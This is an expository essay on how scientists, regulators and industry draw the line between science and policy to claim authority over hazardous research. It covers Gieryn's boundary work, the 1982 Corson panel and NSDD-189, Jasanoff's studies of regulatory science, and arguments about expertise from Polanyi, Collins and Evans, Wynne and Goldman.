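# Boundary work and the claim that scientists should govern their own hazardous research

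## What boundary work is and how it protects scientists' independence

A self-governance claim is the claim that researchers should judge the risks of their own work and set its limits. For example, molecular biologists might argue that they should decide which gene-splicing experiments are too dangerous to run, because nobody else understands well enough what could go wrong. Geneticists made a famous version of this claim at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and AI researchers make it now. Sociologists treat it as a form of boundary work, which means describing science in a way that distinguishes it from something else and supports scientists' authority, resources or independence.

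An appeal to academic freedom differs from a claim to self-governance. Academic freedom is a right to inquire, teach and publish without political interference. In the United States it has constitutional backing. The AAUP, the American professors' association, quotes a court's description of it as "a special concern of the First Amendment". A virologist can insist on that right and still accept that a board of outsiders should decide which viruses may be brought into the lab. Someone who claims self-governance argues that insiders should make that decision because outsiders lack the necessary competence. Ordinary lobbying usually doesn't include that argument. A trade association that wants a looser rule tells legislators that the rule costs too much, without questioning their fitness to judge the matter. Real documents often combine all three appeals.

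### How scientists draw the line in practice

Philosophers and sociologists long tried to define what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, under which a theory that no observation could refute is not scientific. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as organized skepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars had given up, because each proposed mark of science either was also found in activities that nobody called scientific or was missing from working laboratories.

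In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) noticed that people still separate science from non-science in practice. For example, school administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn therefore set aside the question of what science essentially is. He asked how scientists draw its boundaries when something depends on where they fall, and what scientists gain by drawing them in one place rather than another.

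Gieryn defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The characteristics can concern the people who do science, their methods, their stock of knowledge, their values or the way they organize their work. The word "selected" matters because science has many characteristics and a speaker has to choose among them. Gieryn studied these choices in what he called public science, meaning the speeches, popular books and policy reports in which scientists address voters and politicians. He compared the technique to the use of a literary foil, as when readers know Sherlock Holmes better because Watson is beside him.

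In his account, scientists do boundary work for three purposes. They may want to expand their authority into territory that another profession holds, to monopolize authority and resources by expelling rivals who also call themselves scientists, or to protect their autonomy. Protecting autonomy means keeping research free from outside control and avoiding blame for what other people do with it. The claim that scientists should govern their own hazardous research is an example of protecting autonomy, though it borrows from the other two purposes.

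Gieryn's example of expansion is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public money and school places for science in Victorian Britain. Churchmen controlled much of education, and engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without much visible help from scientists. Tyndall described science as empirical, skeptical and practically useful when he argued against the churchmen, but as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*, when he argued against the engineers. He said it searched for causes that practical workers such as brewers never reach. The two descriptions were inconsistent, but each suited the opponent it was aimed at. They did not always work. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, Tyndall pressed for more fundamental research, lost to the engineers and resigned in protest in 1882.

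The phrenology dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is an example of monopolization. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's mental faculties from the bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists and their allies replied that the theory was too vague to test and that George Combe, its loudest advocate, was pursuing religious and political ends. The two sides also fought over who was fit to judge. Combe told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton answered that an ignorant public could not see the finer points, and challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe objected that the experts could not be impartial because most had already declared their contempt. Combe lost the dispute. The university denied him its chair of logic, and the British Association would not let him form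 a phrenological section.

Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998) later extended the approach to cold fusion, organic farming and the US Congress's attempts to separate natural from social science. He found no stable criterion that separated science from non-science in every dispute. He argued that people in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms decide whom to believe by relying on "maps" that place some speakers inside science and others outside it, and that the contestants keep redrawing these maps.

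### The Academy panel of 1982

The last of the three cases in the 1983 paper bears most directly on self-governance. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that American science and technology were helping the Soviet Union build up its military, and they wanted tighter controls on what scientists could publish and whom they could meet. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, dated the new controls to February 1980, when the sponsor of a conference on bubble memory, a form of computer storage, learned that it would need an export license before admitting scientists from communist countries. Gieryn reports that in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, although none of the papers was classified.

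By then the National Academy of Sciences, a private body whose charter obliges it to advise the federal government, had a panel at work on the question. The panel produced the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), often called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, the physicist Dale Corson. Most of the 19 members came from universities, but the panel also included industrialists, a former under secretary of defense and a former director of the National Security Agency. The Defense Department helped to pay for the study, and intelligence officers gave the panel three secret briefings. Gieryn acknowledges the mixed membership but still treats the report as boundary work on behalf of science, because its recommendations suited scientists so well in holding that most scientific communication should stay free of government restraint.

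Gieryn finds four arguments in the National Academies panel's report. In one, the panel isolated a core of science by separating the production of knowledge from its use. It described university scientists as creating and evaluating knowledge as an end in itself, and as sharing theory and data in their papers and conversations. Weapons makers, it said, need the "know-how" or "recipes" for turning a principle into a manufactured product. The panel added that know-how is rarely conveyed well in writing or brief conversation, and that a visitor acquires it only by working for a long time alongside people who already have it.

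The panel then argued that technology was not leaking from this core. It accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But in the serious cases it examined, it had seen "no documented examples" in which open scientific communication was the direct cause. The Soviets had obtained the technology through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trading and resale through third countries. The panel also doubted that the Soviet military could make quick use of university science, since Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy cut them off from their own country's researchers.

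Controls would also do harm at home. Able researchers and students would avoid restricted fields, which were the ones with the most military value. American physicists would lose contact with Soviet colleagues in areas where the Soviets were strong, such as plasma physics. Errors would go uncorrected for longer because fewer people could check the work, and industry would get new results later.

The panel therefore concluded that the country should prefer "security by accomplishment" to "security through secrecy", because it would be safer staying ahead than trying to hide what it knew. Staying ahead costs money, and the panel noted that federal funding for universities, in constant dollars, had leveled off about 15 years earlier.

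Gieryn's main observation is that the panel separated basic from applied research in some arguments and connected them in others. In arguing against controls, it told legislators that basic research in universities was remote from military hardware, and it blamed leaks on companies, smugglers and spies. When it asked them for funding, it presented basic research as a source of weapons and the foundation of American technological leadership. It cited radar, which arrived just in time for the defense of Britain, and the transistor, whose free publication in the early 1950s gave the American electronics industry its lead.

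The two descriptions can both be true, as Gieryn says, because basic knowledge can become applied knowledge with time. The panel estimated that this takes perhaps 10 to 20 years. But Soviet engineers could wait that long as well as American ones could. The panel replied that American industry absorbs new science faster than its rivals do, so openness helps both sides but helps the United States more. Gieryn's summary omits this substantive argument about industrial capacity.

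His quotations also make the panel's line look sharper than it was. He has the panel recommending that no restrictions apply to "any area of university research", and stops there. The panel's sentence goes on "be it basic or applied, unless", and then sets four conditions, all of which a technology must meet before any restriction is justified:

- it is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
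- it has identifiable direct military applications, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving fast but offered no military advantage, so it failed the test. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was a mature field, so it failed too. Part of microelectronics might pass. For such "gray areas", where classification would be too much, the panel would let the government bar nationals of designated countries from working on government-funded projects. The funding agency could also see manuscripts and ask for changes within 60 days, but it could not order them. The university would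 keep the right to publish, subject to the government's legal power to classify work it had paid for.

Gieryn's evidence that the panel blurred the line between basic and applied research when it suited is also weak at one point. He credits the panel with the remark that the distinction was becoming less relevant at the cutting edge. Wallerstein wrote this in a historical appendix, to explain why officials in the 1970s had begun to worry about losing technology. In that context, the remark is a reason for more control and has nothing to do with asking for funds. The passages on radar, the transistor and technological leadership are enough to support Gieryn's reading without it. However, the panel sought to protect nearly all university research, including applied work, so it is wrong to picture it as protecting basic research by separating it cleanly from applied research. It also conceded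 that universities were moving closer to product development and that the danger there might grow.

In its report, the National Academies panel claimed only partial self-governance for scientists. It made the government responsible for defining which technical areas warranted controls, but asked outsiders to keep to a few narrow areas, accept a heavy burden of proof and leave the final decision on unclassified papers to the universities.

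### The directive of 1985 and what remains of it

In December 1982 the White House issued a study order with the same title as the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*. It set up an interagency group to write a policy for "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information, taking the panel's recommendations into account. Restrictions continued in the meantime, and the Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report* (February 1985) traced most of them to worries about national security.

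In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict its conduct or reporting in any other way "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

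The directive cites Corson's study and repeats its finding that universities and open communication had contributed little to the leakage. Like the panel, it protects applied research and separates science from industry by whether people normally publish the results. It was more generous to scientists than the panel in having no gray area, so an agency must either classify the work or leave it alone. It was less generous on export controls. The panel had asked the government not to use export regulations against gray-area university research, but the directive's exception for statutes left room for laws of that kind. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on these controls, judged that the directive reflected the panel's advice only imperfectly.

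Scientists at the time were mostly pleased with the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a comment in *Physics Today*, welcomed it on behalf of a scientific community that "fought hard for this policy". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported relief among academics but warned of a loophole that a careful reader could find in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

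NSDD-189, the 1985 directive, is still in effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it "still-current", Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) gives its researchers the directive's definition of the term, and COGR, an association of research universities, noted in September 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive. Mayer Brown also sees signs that the government is narrowing its protection when projects or collaborators look risky.

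The newer rules mostly govern funding and partners rather than the content of papers. According to a summary by the AAU, another university association, Congress used the defense authorization act for 2025 to bar Defense Department funds from universities that do fundamental research with certain listed entities, and extended the requirements in the act for 2026. In January 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a ban on fundamental-research awards to companies on a list of Chinese military companies, along with plans for automated vetting and continuous monitoring. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, takes up the same measures for federal research more widely. Its research security plans build on a presidential memorandum from Donald Trump's first term,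 not on NSDD-189.

Scientists have thus kept most of the freedom to publish unclassified results that they won in 1985, but the government now has more say in who does the research and with whom. The panel had itself offered a similar compromise when it agreed that the government might keep some foreign nationals off gray-area projects, but the new rules apply to fundamental research in general.

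### Why Gieryn does not call it bad faith

Gieryn draws on an older debate about ideology to argue that boundary work is more than scientists saying whatever brings in money and keeps inspectors out. One school of sociologists, following Talcott Parsons, explained ideologies by strain: people in a role face conflicting demands, and an ideology helps them live with the conflict. Another, following Marx and Karl Mannheim, explained ideologies by interest, as tools people use in a struggle for advantage. Gieryn took from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz the suggestion that both explanations can be right at once, and used each to explain something different.

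Scientists can describe science in different ways because it contains real tensions, or strains. It is both theoretical and empirical, both pure and applied, and open for anyone to check, though in practice only experts can check it. Scientists live with these strains whether or not a politician is listening, but their interests guide which description they choose on a given occasion. Tyndall emphasized the usefulness of science when dealing with churchmen and its purity when dealing with engineers, and the Academy panel emphasized the distance between a physics seminar and a missile factory. Gieryn holds that nobody can accuse them of "bad faith", because each emphasized something true. He adds that explaining their descriptions as mere fictions would require assuming "an unrealistically gullible public" as well as a cynical profession.

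A weakness of Gieryn's account is that interests can be made to explain almost any choice after the fact. The panel's protection of university research serves universities, but so might its concession of a gray area, if that made the panel more credible. Gieryn's case is strongest where he can show one speaker changing his description of science to suit his purpose, as Tyndall did with different opponents. The gray-area passages, which Gieryn leaves out, are harder to explain by interests. Former defense and intelligence officials sat on the panel, and the concession may simply reflect what they thought.

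Showing whom a claim serves does not refute it. The Edinburgh anatomists had posts and reputations to protect when they rejected phrenology, but phrenology was still wrong. Gieryn respects this limit in the Academy case, leaving the public and its legislators to debate whether the recommendations were good for national security. The panel's finding that open science had leaked little of military importance suited universities, but it also had decent evidence behind it. Six panel members with the highest security clearance attended further intelligence briefings and reported, in a memorandum to the full National Academies panel, little evidence that open scientific communication had mattered much in past losses of military technology. The briefings came from intelligence agencies, which had no obvious reason to favor the universities. The finding could still have been wrong, since leaks through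 conversation leave few traces, and the panel admitted that a lack of documented cases did not show a lack of Soviet effort.

However, the panel also called the remaining risk "acceptable", which no intelligence briefing could have established. That requires judging how much military danger a country should run for the sake of faster science, free speech and trade, and scientists have no special training in making that judgement. Experts who advise governments constantly face the same problem of moving from reporting findings to judging what is acceptable, and Sheila Jasanoff later studied how they handle it inside the US regulatory agencies.

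## How scientific advice decides who may judge a risk

Gieryn's examples mostly show scientists drawing the boundaries of science. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science policy now at Harvard, found that officials, companies and campaigners also draw them in government regulation. In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987), she studied American disputes over chemicals suspected of causing cancer and argued that each party described the line between science and policy to suit its own interests. Whether a question is called "science" or "policy" determines whether scientists or the government decide it.

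The disputes arose because Congress, in the environmental laws of the 1970s, told regulators to act before harm occurred. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore could not wait for proof that a pesticide had killed people. It relied largely on experiments that gave animals high doses, and it needed assumptions to estimate the risk to a person who eats traces of the pesticide. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, gives the main ones: no dose is completely safe, cancer rates fall in proportion to the dose, and humans resemble the most sensitive test animals. Manufacturers called these cautious assumptions scientifically untenable. The choice of assumptions could decide whether a product stayed on the market, so the parties fought over who should choose them.

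The EPA described the assumptions as policy or as fact, depending on which helped at the time. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, traces them to seven "cancer principles" that the agency used against the pesticide DDT in 1972. By 1975, when it moved against heptachlor and chlordane, there were seventeen. Velsicol, which made both of those pesticides, wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the principles. The EPA stressed in reply that they were policy, and supported them by citing its own official announcements rather than scientific journals. Yet it also asked the judge to accept them as facts, which would have spared it from proving them.

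### Three disputed distinctions

The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "trans-science" in 1972 for questions that can be put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. For example, whether a trace of pesticide causes one extra cancer in a million people is a question of fact, but no laboratory could keep enough animals to settle it. The label protects scientists' reputation, because the questions experts dispute most openly no longer count as science. It also reduces their influence, since it leaves open who should answer those questions. Weinberg favored an adversary procedure, in which the two sides argue their case much as they would in court.

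In 1979 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave much the same questions another name, "science policy". This name suited regulators. If choosing assumptions was a kind of policy, the choice belonged to the officials who carried out the law, and they could choose cautious assumptions without first winning a scientific argument. Industry objected, according to *Boundary Work in Regulatory Controversies*, a York University graduate student's account of Jasanoff's work.

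Industry preferred to separate risk assessment (estimating how large a risk is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Companies tended to think that environmentalists had captured the EPA. If outside scientists estimated the risks, the agency would no longer control the assumptions behind the estimates and would decide only how to respond to them. Early in the Reagan administration, critics of the agencies proposed that one central body assess risks for every agency.

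The National Research Council, the advisory arm of the National Academies, took up the question in a 1983 report known as the Red Book. Its committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and managing them. But it rejected the proposed central body and left both jobs with each agency, so the agencies kept control of the assumptions. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, call this influential boundary work, because the committee fended off the White House by labelling risk assessment a science. They add that the label later hurt regulators, because opponents could accuse them of departing from pure science whenever they used their judgement.

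That description makes the Red Book sound simpler than it was. In a passage that Jasanoff quoted in 1992, the committee says that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of the choices in a risk assessment. Regulators and their critics mostly took up the distinction and ignored this qualification.

Almost everyone favored peer review, but they disagreed about who should count as peers. In peer review at a journal, the editor asks a few specialists whether a paper is fit to publish. Companies wanted scientists outside the government to review the EPA's risk assessments, and expected these scientists to be less cautious than the agency. Public interest groups also called for peer review after John Todhunter, a senior EPA official, departed from the agency's usual way of interpreting evidence in judging formaldehyde's cancer risk. They wanted the review done by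 the agency's own staff, who would probably have overruled him.

The EPA also used peer review to its advantage. In 1986 the White House budget office, which considered the agency's new cancer guidelines too cautious, held them up. Jasanoff reports that the EPA got them published with the help of a powerful congressman and the agency's Science Advisory Board, a committee of outside experts that had reviewed and approved them.

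In 2003 the budget office proposed to supervise outside peer review of important scientific documents across the federal government, perhaps 200 or more a year. Its first draft treated agency funding, but not company funding, as a possible conflict of interest for scientists. Jasanoff usually stayed out of current controversies, but she wrote to the office asking it to withdraw the plan, which would have moved final control over the review from the regulators to the White House. The office revised the plan substantially, dropping the one-sided rule, narrowing the range of documents that needed the strictest review and giving agencies more freedom over how to conduct reviews. It cited her research in the revised version, but still assumed that review by outside scientists would make regulatory science more objective in a straightforward way.

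### Regulatory science and the ozone standard

Jasanoff developed the argument in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), whose title refers to scientific advisory committees as an extra branch of government. According to Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, the book's key insight is that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and receive advice, rather than starting with a fixed one.

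The book also introduced her account of regulatory science, which is science produced or assessed to support a policy decision. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff 1993) contrasts it with research science. University researchers look for original findings, publish them, work without a fixed deadline and answer mainly to other specialists. Regulatory scientists mostly work for government or industry, under legal deadlines. Their studies often go unpublished, and they answer to Congress, the courts and the press. Their methods are less settled, and the money at stake gives every party a reason to press for the interpretation it likes. Experts also differ over whether a false alarm is worse than a missed hazard, which philosophers discuss as the problem of inductive risk. Jasanoff warns that the two kinds are idealized types that real science seldom fits neatly.

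In ordinary research, scientists who build on a finding tend to discover if it is wrong. A regulatory finding leads to a decision instead, and Jasanoff argues that without that test, people can judge it only by how the agency arrived at it.

The ozone standard is her clearest example of why the procedure matters. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA limits ozone in outdoor air to protect public health. When the agency reviewed the limit in the late 1970s, its scientific advisers criticized the data and reasoning behind its proposed figure. The agency bypassed them by assembling another panel under Carl Shy, a scientist known to favor stricter controls, and asking it to endorse the proposal.

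The EPA also argued that some of the disputed points were outside its advisers' role, including the meaning of "adverse health effect", which it called a matter of policy that it could settle alone. The argument had some merit, because doctors can measure a small, temporary loss of breathing capacity, but whether to call it adverse depends partly on how much discomfort the law ought to prevent. Still, medical knowledge also bears on the answer, and the agency claimed sole authority over the question just after receiving its advisers' criticism. The American Petroleum Institute sued, and scientists and policy analysts attacked the agency's conduct. In 1981 a federal appeals court called the failure to consult the advisers fully a serious lapse but upheld the standard because the rest of the record supported it.

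In the next review, the EPA no longer insisted that its advisers keep to science. By then it had a standing Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress had required in 1977. The committee met the agency's staff at least twice, once to discuss a survey of the scientific evidence and once to discuss a paper giving the reasons for the proposed limit. Its members discussed what "adverse health effect" meant and how to estimate the risk, and they eventually supported the approach to risk assessment that had troubled the earlier advisers.

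Jasanoff credits negotiation for much of this change, citing transcripts of the committee's meetings. But she acknowledges that the EPA had improved its methods in the meantime, so we can't tell from this case how much of the committee's support came from better methods and how much from negotiation. The first review is also an imperfect example of failure, because the standard survived in court and the agency mainly lost credibility.

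Scientists can impose the boundary too, as they did with Alar, a chemical that growers used on plants. The EPA's pesticide office concluded from animal tests that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market. The agency's scientific panel ruled that all the tests were too flawed to estimate the risk. The agency then felt it could only ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies. In effect, the panel had decided how much evidence the government needed before it could act, which is partly a policy question. The new studies apparently confirmed the danger, an environmental group published its own alarming estimate of the risk, and Uniroyal withdrew Alar under pressure from consumers.

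Things went better with sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid a scientific federation to assess them, and the federation's panel first recommended warning labels. After hearing from consumers, the food industry and researchers at a public meeting, the panel instead recommended banning sulfites on some foods, especially the fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition.

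The sweetener aspartame fits Jasanoff's argument less well. The FDA set up a board of three scientists to hear the evidence, and kept it strictly apart from the decision about what to do. The board wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumors, but the FDA overruled it and approved some uses. Jasanoff counts the board as a failure because it gave the agency little useful guidance. Yet the FDA apparently kept its credibility, even though it had separated the scientists from the decision and then overruled them. Her cases support negotiation as a good way to win acceptance for a decision, but they don't show that it is always necessary.

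Jasanoff objected to the belief that someone can sort questions into scientific and political ones before the discussion starts, but she still wanted scientists and officials to have separate roles. An outside committee can certify that the evidence meets scientific standards only if people see the committee as independent.

### Boundary organizations

An agency that negotiates with its advisers under one administrator can stop doing so under the next. The political scientist David Guston looked for a more durable arrangement, and in *Between Politics and Science* (2000) he describes boundary organizations, which work between scientists and politicians, involve people from both groups and answer to both. An organization that depends on both sides has a reason not to let either take over. Lemos and Kirchhoff write in *Boundary organizations* that such organizations keep politicians from distorting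 science and scientists from dominating policy.

The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry founded in 1980, fits this description. The two adversaries jointly funded research on the health effects of exhaust fumes, while panels and reviews kept both at a distance from the results. Jasanoff reports that when the EPA found problems in a consultant's research on carbon monoxide, it asked the institute for a new study, which the institute published in 1989 without starting a political fight. However, the institute's job was to find out how carbon monoxide affects people with heart disease. It did not have to decide how much carbon monoxide the public should breathe, and shared funding would not have made that choice any less political.

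### The objection that this leaves out who is right

Jasanoff explains how people win the authority to judge a risk, but she says much less about whether they judge it correctly. In the Alar case, she says the public trusted the environmental group because it seemed more disinterested than the EPA and its panel. She notes that the group relied partly on studies the panel had rejected, but she doesn't say whose estimate was better, which a parent deciding whether to buy apples would want to know.

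In *The third wave of science studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) argued that scholars in their field had made a good case for letting more people into technical decisions, but had blurred the difference between experts and the public so much that they could no longer say how far participation should extend. Collins and Evans called for a theory of who has relevant expertise, separate from the question of who has a political right to take part.

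Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, applies Jasanoff's method to her own field. If scientists' claims to authority serve their interests, a sociologist's might too, and Sudall complains that Jasanoff gives no reason to believe hers. This objection is fair against the sweeping claim that all expert authority is merely a tool of some interest, but it does little to undermine Jasanoff's studies of regulation, which support her account of what the parties said with court records, testimony and transcripts. The sociologist John Abraham took a more moderate view, quoted in Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, that social and political factors heavily influence regulatory science but do not make it "simply politics by another name".

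Jasanoff later argued that regulators often ask questions that no specialist can settle. In 2005 she wrote that experts who answer such questions exercise judgement on the public's behalf, so the public needs to know whose judgement to trust and why. She wanted experts to answer to the people their advice affects as well as to other specialists. In *Serviceable Truths* (2015), she applied a similar idea to the law, arguing that the central question about a scientific claim in a legal proceeding is how much deference it deserves, rather than how good it is. In her view, courts should largely accept what scientists tell them on some matters but put fairness and accountability first on others.

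She therefore does not treat every claim as equally good. With Simmet she also rejected the charge that scholars like her reduce facts to politics, and argued that public facts last when people can see how experts reached them, criticize them and appeal against them. But these arguments only partly answer the objection, because anyone assessing a risk has to look at the evidence as well as at who is presenting it. A court can't decide how much deference a claim deserves without some idea of how well supported it is, and an open procedure can still produce a wrong estimate.

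Her work does supply three questions to ask about disputes over hazardous research: which part of the dispute has been labelled technical, who labelled it, and who gets to decide as a result. In the first ozone review, the EPA labelled the meaning of "adverse health effect" a policy question and so tried to keep the decision from its scientific advisers. Researchers who claim the right to govern their own work do the reverse by treating how much danger is acceptable as a technical question, which leaves the decision with them.

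## The argument that only insiders can judge, premise by premise

Treating acceptable danger as a technical matter is one step in a longer argument for self-governance. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Judging the risk of an experiment takes specialist knowledge.
2. Only the people who do that kind of research have this knowledge.
3. Anyone who can judge how large a risk is can also judge whether it is acceptable.
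4. Researchers will act on their judgement even when it goes against their own interests.
5. Outside control does more harm than good.

Specialist knowledge alone would entitle researchers only to estimate the risk. To claim the right to set the limits as well, they have to show that deciding whether to accept a risk takes the same competence as measuring it, that they will restrain themselves when they should, and that the alternatives to self-governance are worse.

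### Specialist knowledge

Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, some of the physicists who had built it worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found that this was impossible. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, asks who except the scientists immersed in the project could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. Most outsiders would not have thought of the question or been able to answer it.

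Specialist knowledge does seem necessary for judging many risks, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and are not significantly more likely to be right when judging under uncertainty. This is a serious problem when an expert has to guess the chance of an accident that has never happened. It matters less when the expert can work out the answer from known physics, as Bethe did, in steps that a colleague can check.

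### Who has the knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best reason to think that only practitioners have the knowledge needed to judge research. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he argued that nobody can fully write down the methods of science, so scientists have to learn them as apprentices learn an art from a master. If he was right, an outsider could read every paper on a virus and still lack part of what a virologist knows. The Academy panel of 1982 said something similar about the know-how of weapons makers.

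Polanyi's example is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could pass on enormous energies, which would have been a more revolutionary finding than nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought them worth repeating, and they appear to have missed nothing. An outsider could have judged the results only by the author's fame and the journal's reputation.

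Polanyi was describing how scientists judge the merit of research, and he said little about how they judge its dangers. He thought no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science. In his account, scientists can reach a common opinion because each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these "overlapping neighbourhoods" link up to cover all of science. On this view, an immunologist can competently criticize a virologist's work without doing any virology. Polanyi's account therefore supports judgement by scientists, a much larger group than the people who do a particular kind of experiment.

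The sociologists Collins and Evans call what such a critic needs interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with those who work in it. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. Collins spent years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he learned to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, though he could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics. AIDS activists in the United States learned the language of clinical trials to take part in decisions about them, and a board of citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied gene-splicing to advise the city on it. Large scientific projects also depend on managers who have never done much of the work they direct. Collins and Evans think such managers need research experience in a related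 science, but not in every field they oversee.

Collins and Evans still limit who can take part. They would leave the scientific judgement on a highly specialized question, such as whether a detector has picked up a gravitational wave, to the "core-set", the perhaps a dozen scientists working on it. All other scientists, even Nobel laureates in other specialties, count as members of the public on that question. This view supports the core-set's claim to judge its own risks, but weakens the position of anyone who speaks for "science" in general.

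Polanyi unintentionally supplied an example. In January 1945, someone on a BBC program asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The people who could have given a better answer were working in secret on the atomic bomb, which first exploded within months.

Collins and Evans also report that scientists just outside the core-set are often more certain of its results than its own members. The members keep hearing objections from their rivals, while scientists outside it hear a simplified account of the work. When a whole profession says that a line of research is safe, much of its confidence may come from people who have never seen how uncertain the evidence is.

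The best-known evidence that relevant knowledge can exist outside science comes from sheep farming. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible, but on June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Scientists expected caesium levels to fall within about three weeks, but they did not, and the government extended the ban indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* puts the number of farms affected across the country at about 9,000, with more than 4 million sheep.

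The sociologist Brian Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that the forecast was wrong because the scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep that ate it.

The farmers whom Wynne interviewed knew other things that the scientists needed. In one experiment, the scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on the ground to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep on the treated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Experts also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on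 the cleaner grass in the valleys, which was so scarce that, one farmer said, it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, though they had no certificates. In their view, it would have been enough for the scientists to learn how to talk to the farmers and use their knowledge, without either group having to master the other's field.

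Wynne's study is good evidence against leaving a risk to one group of specialists, but it doesn't show that the general public could have done better. The farmers were practitioners too, with decades of experience of those hills and sheep, and they could not have measured the caesium without scientists. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, so part of the trouble was that officials listened to the wrong scientists.

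Knowledge of a laboratory experiment's risk is divided among specialists in much the same way. The danger from a modified virus depends on how often people in laboratories make mistakes, what the virus does in the body, how it spreads through a population and how well hospitals could cope. A virologist may know more than anyone else about what the virus does in the body but little about the other three. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, observes that questions about the safety and security of pathogen research have usually come from people outside it, in fields such as biosecurity and epidemiology.

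### How an outsider can choose between experts

Practitioners could reply that an outsider still has no way to tell which expert to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't check their technical claims. The novice can still look at how each expert argues, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications and reputations, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

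Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record, even though checking past answers would seem to take expertise, because a claim can become easier to check with time. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Let H be the claim that an experiment is safe, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. By the rules of probability, their agreement should change the novice's odds on H by this factor:

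[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

Suppose X is four times as likely to call the experiment safe if it is safe as if it isn't. If X calls it safe, the novice's odds that it is safe are multiplied by four. If Y is equally reliable and has studied the question independently, Y's agreement multiplies them by four again, for a total of sixteen. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by only one, so it adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

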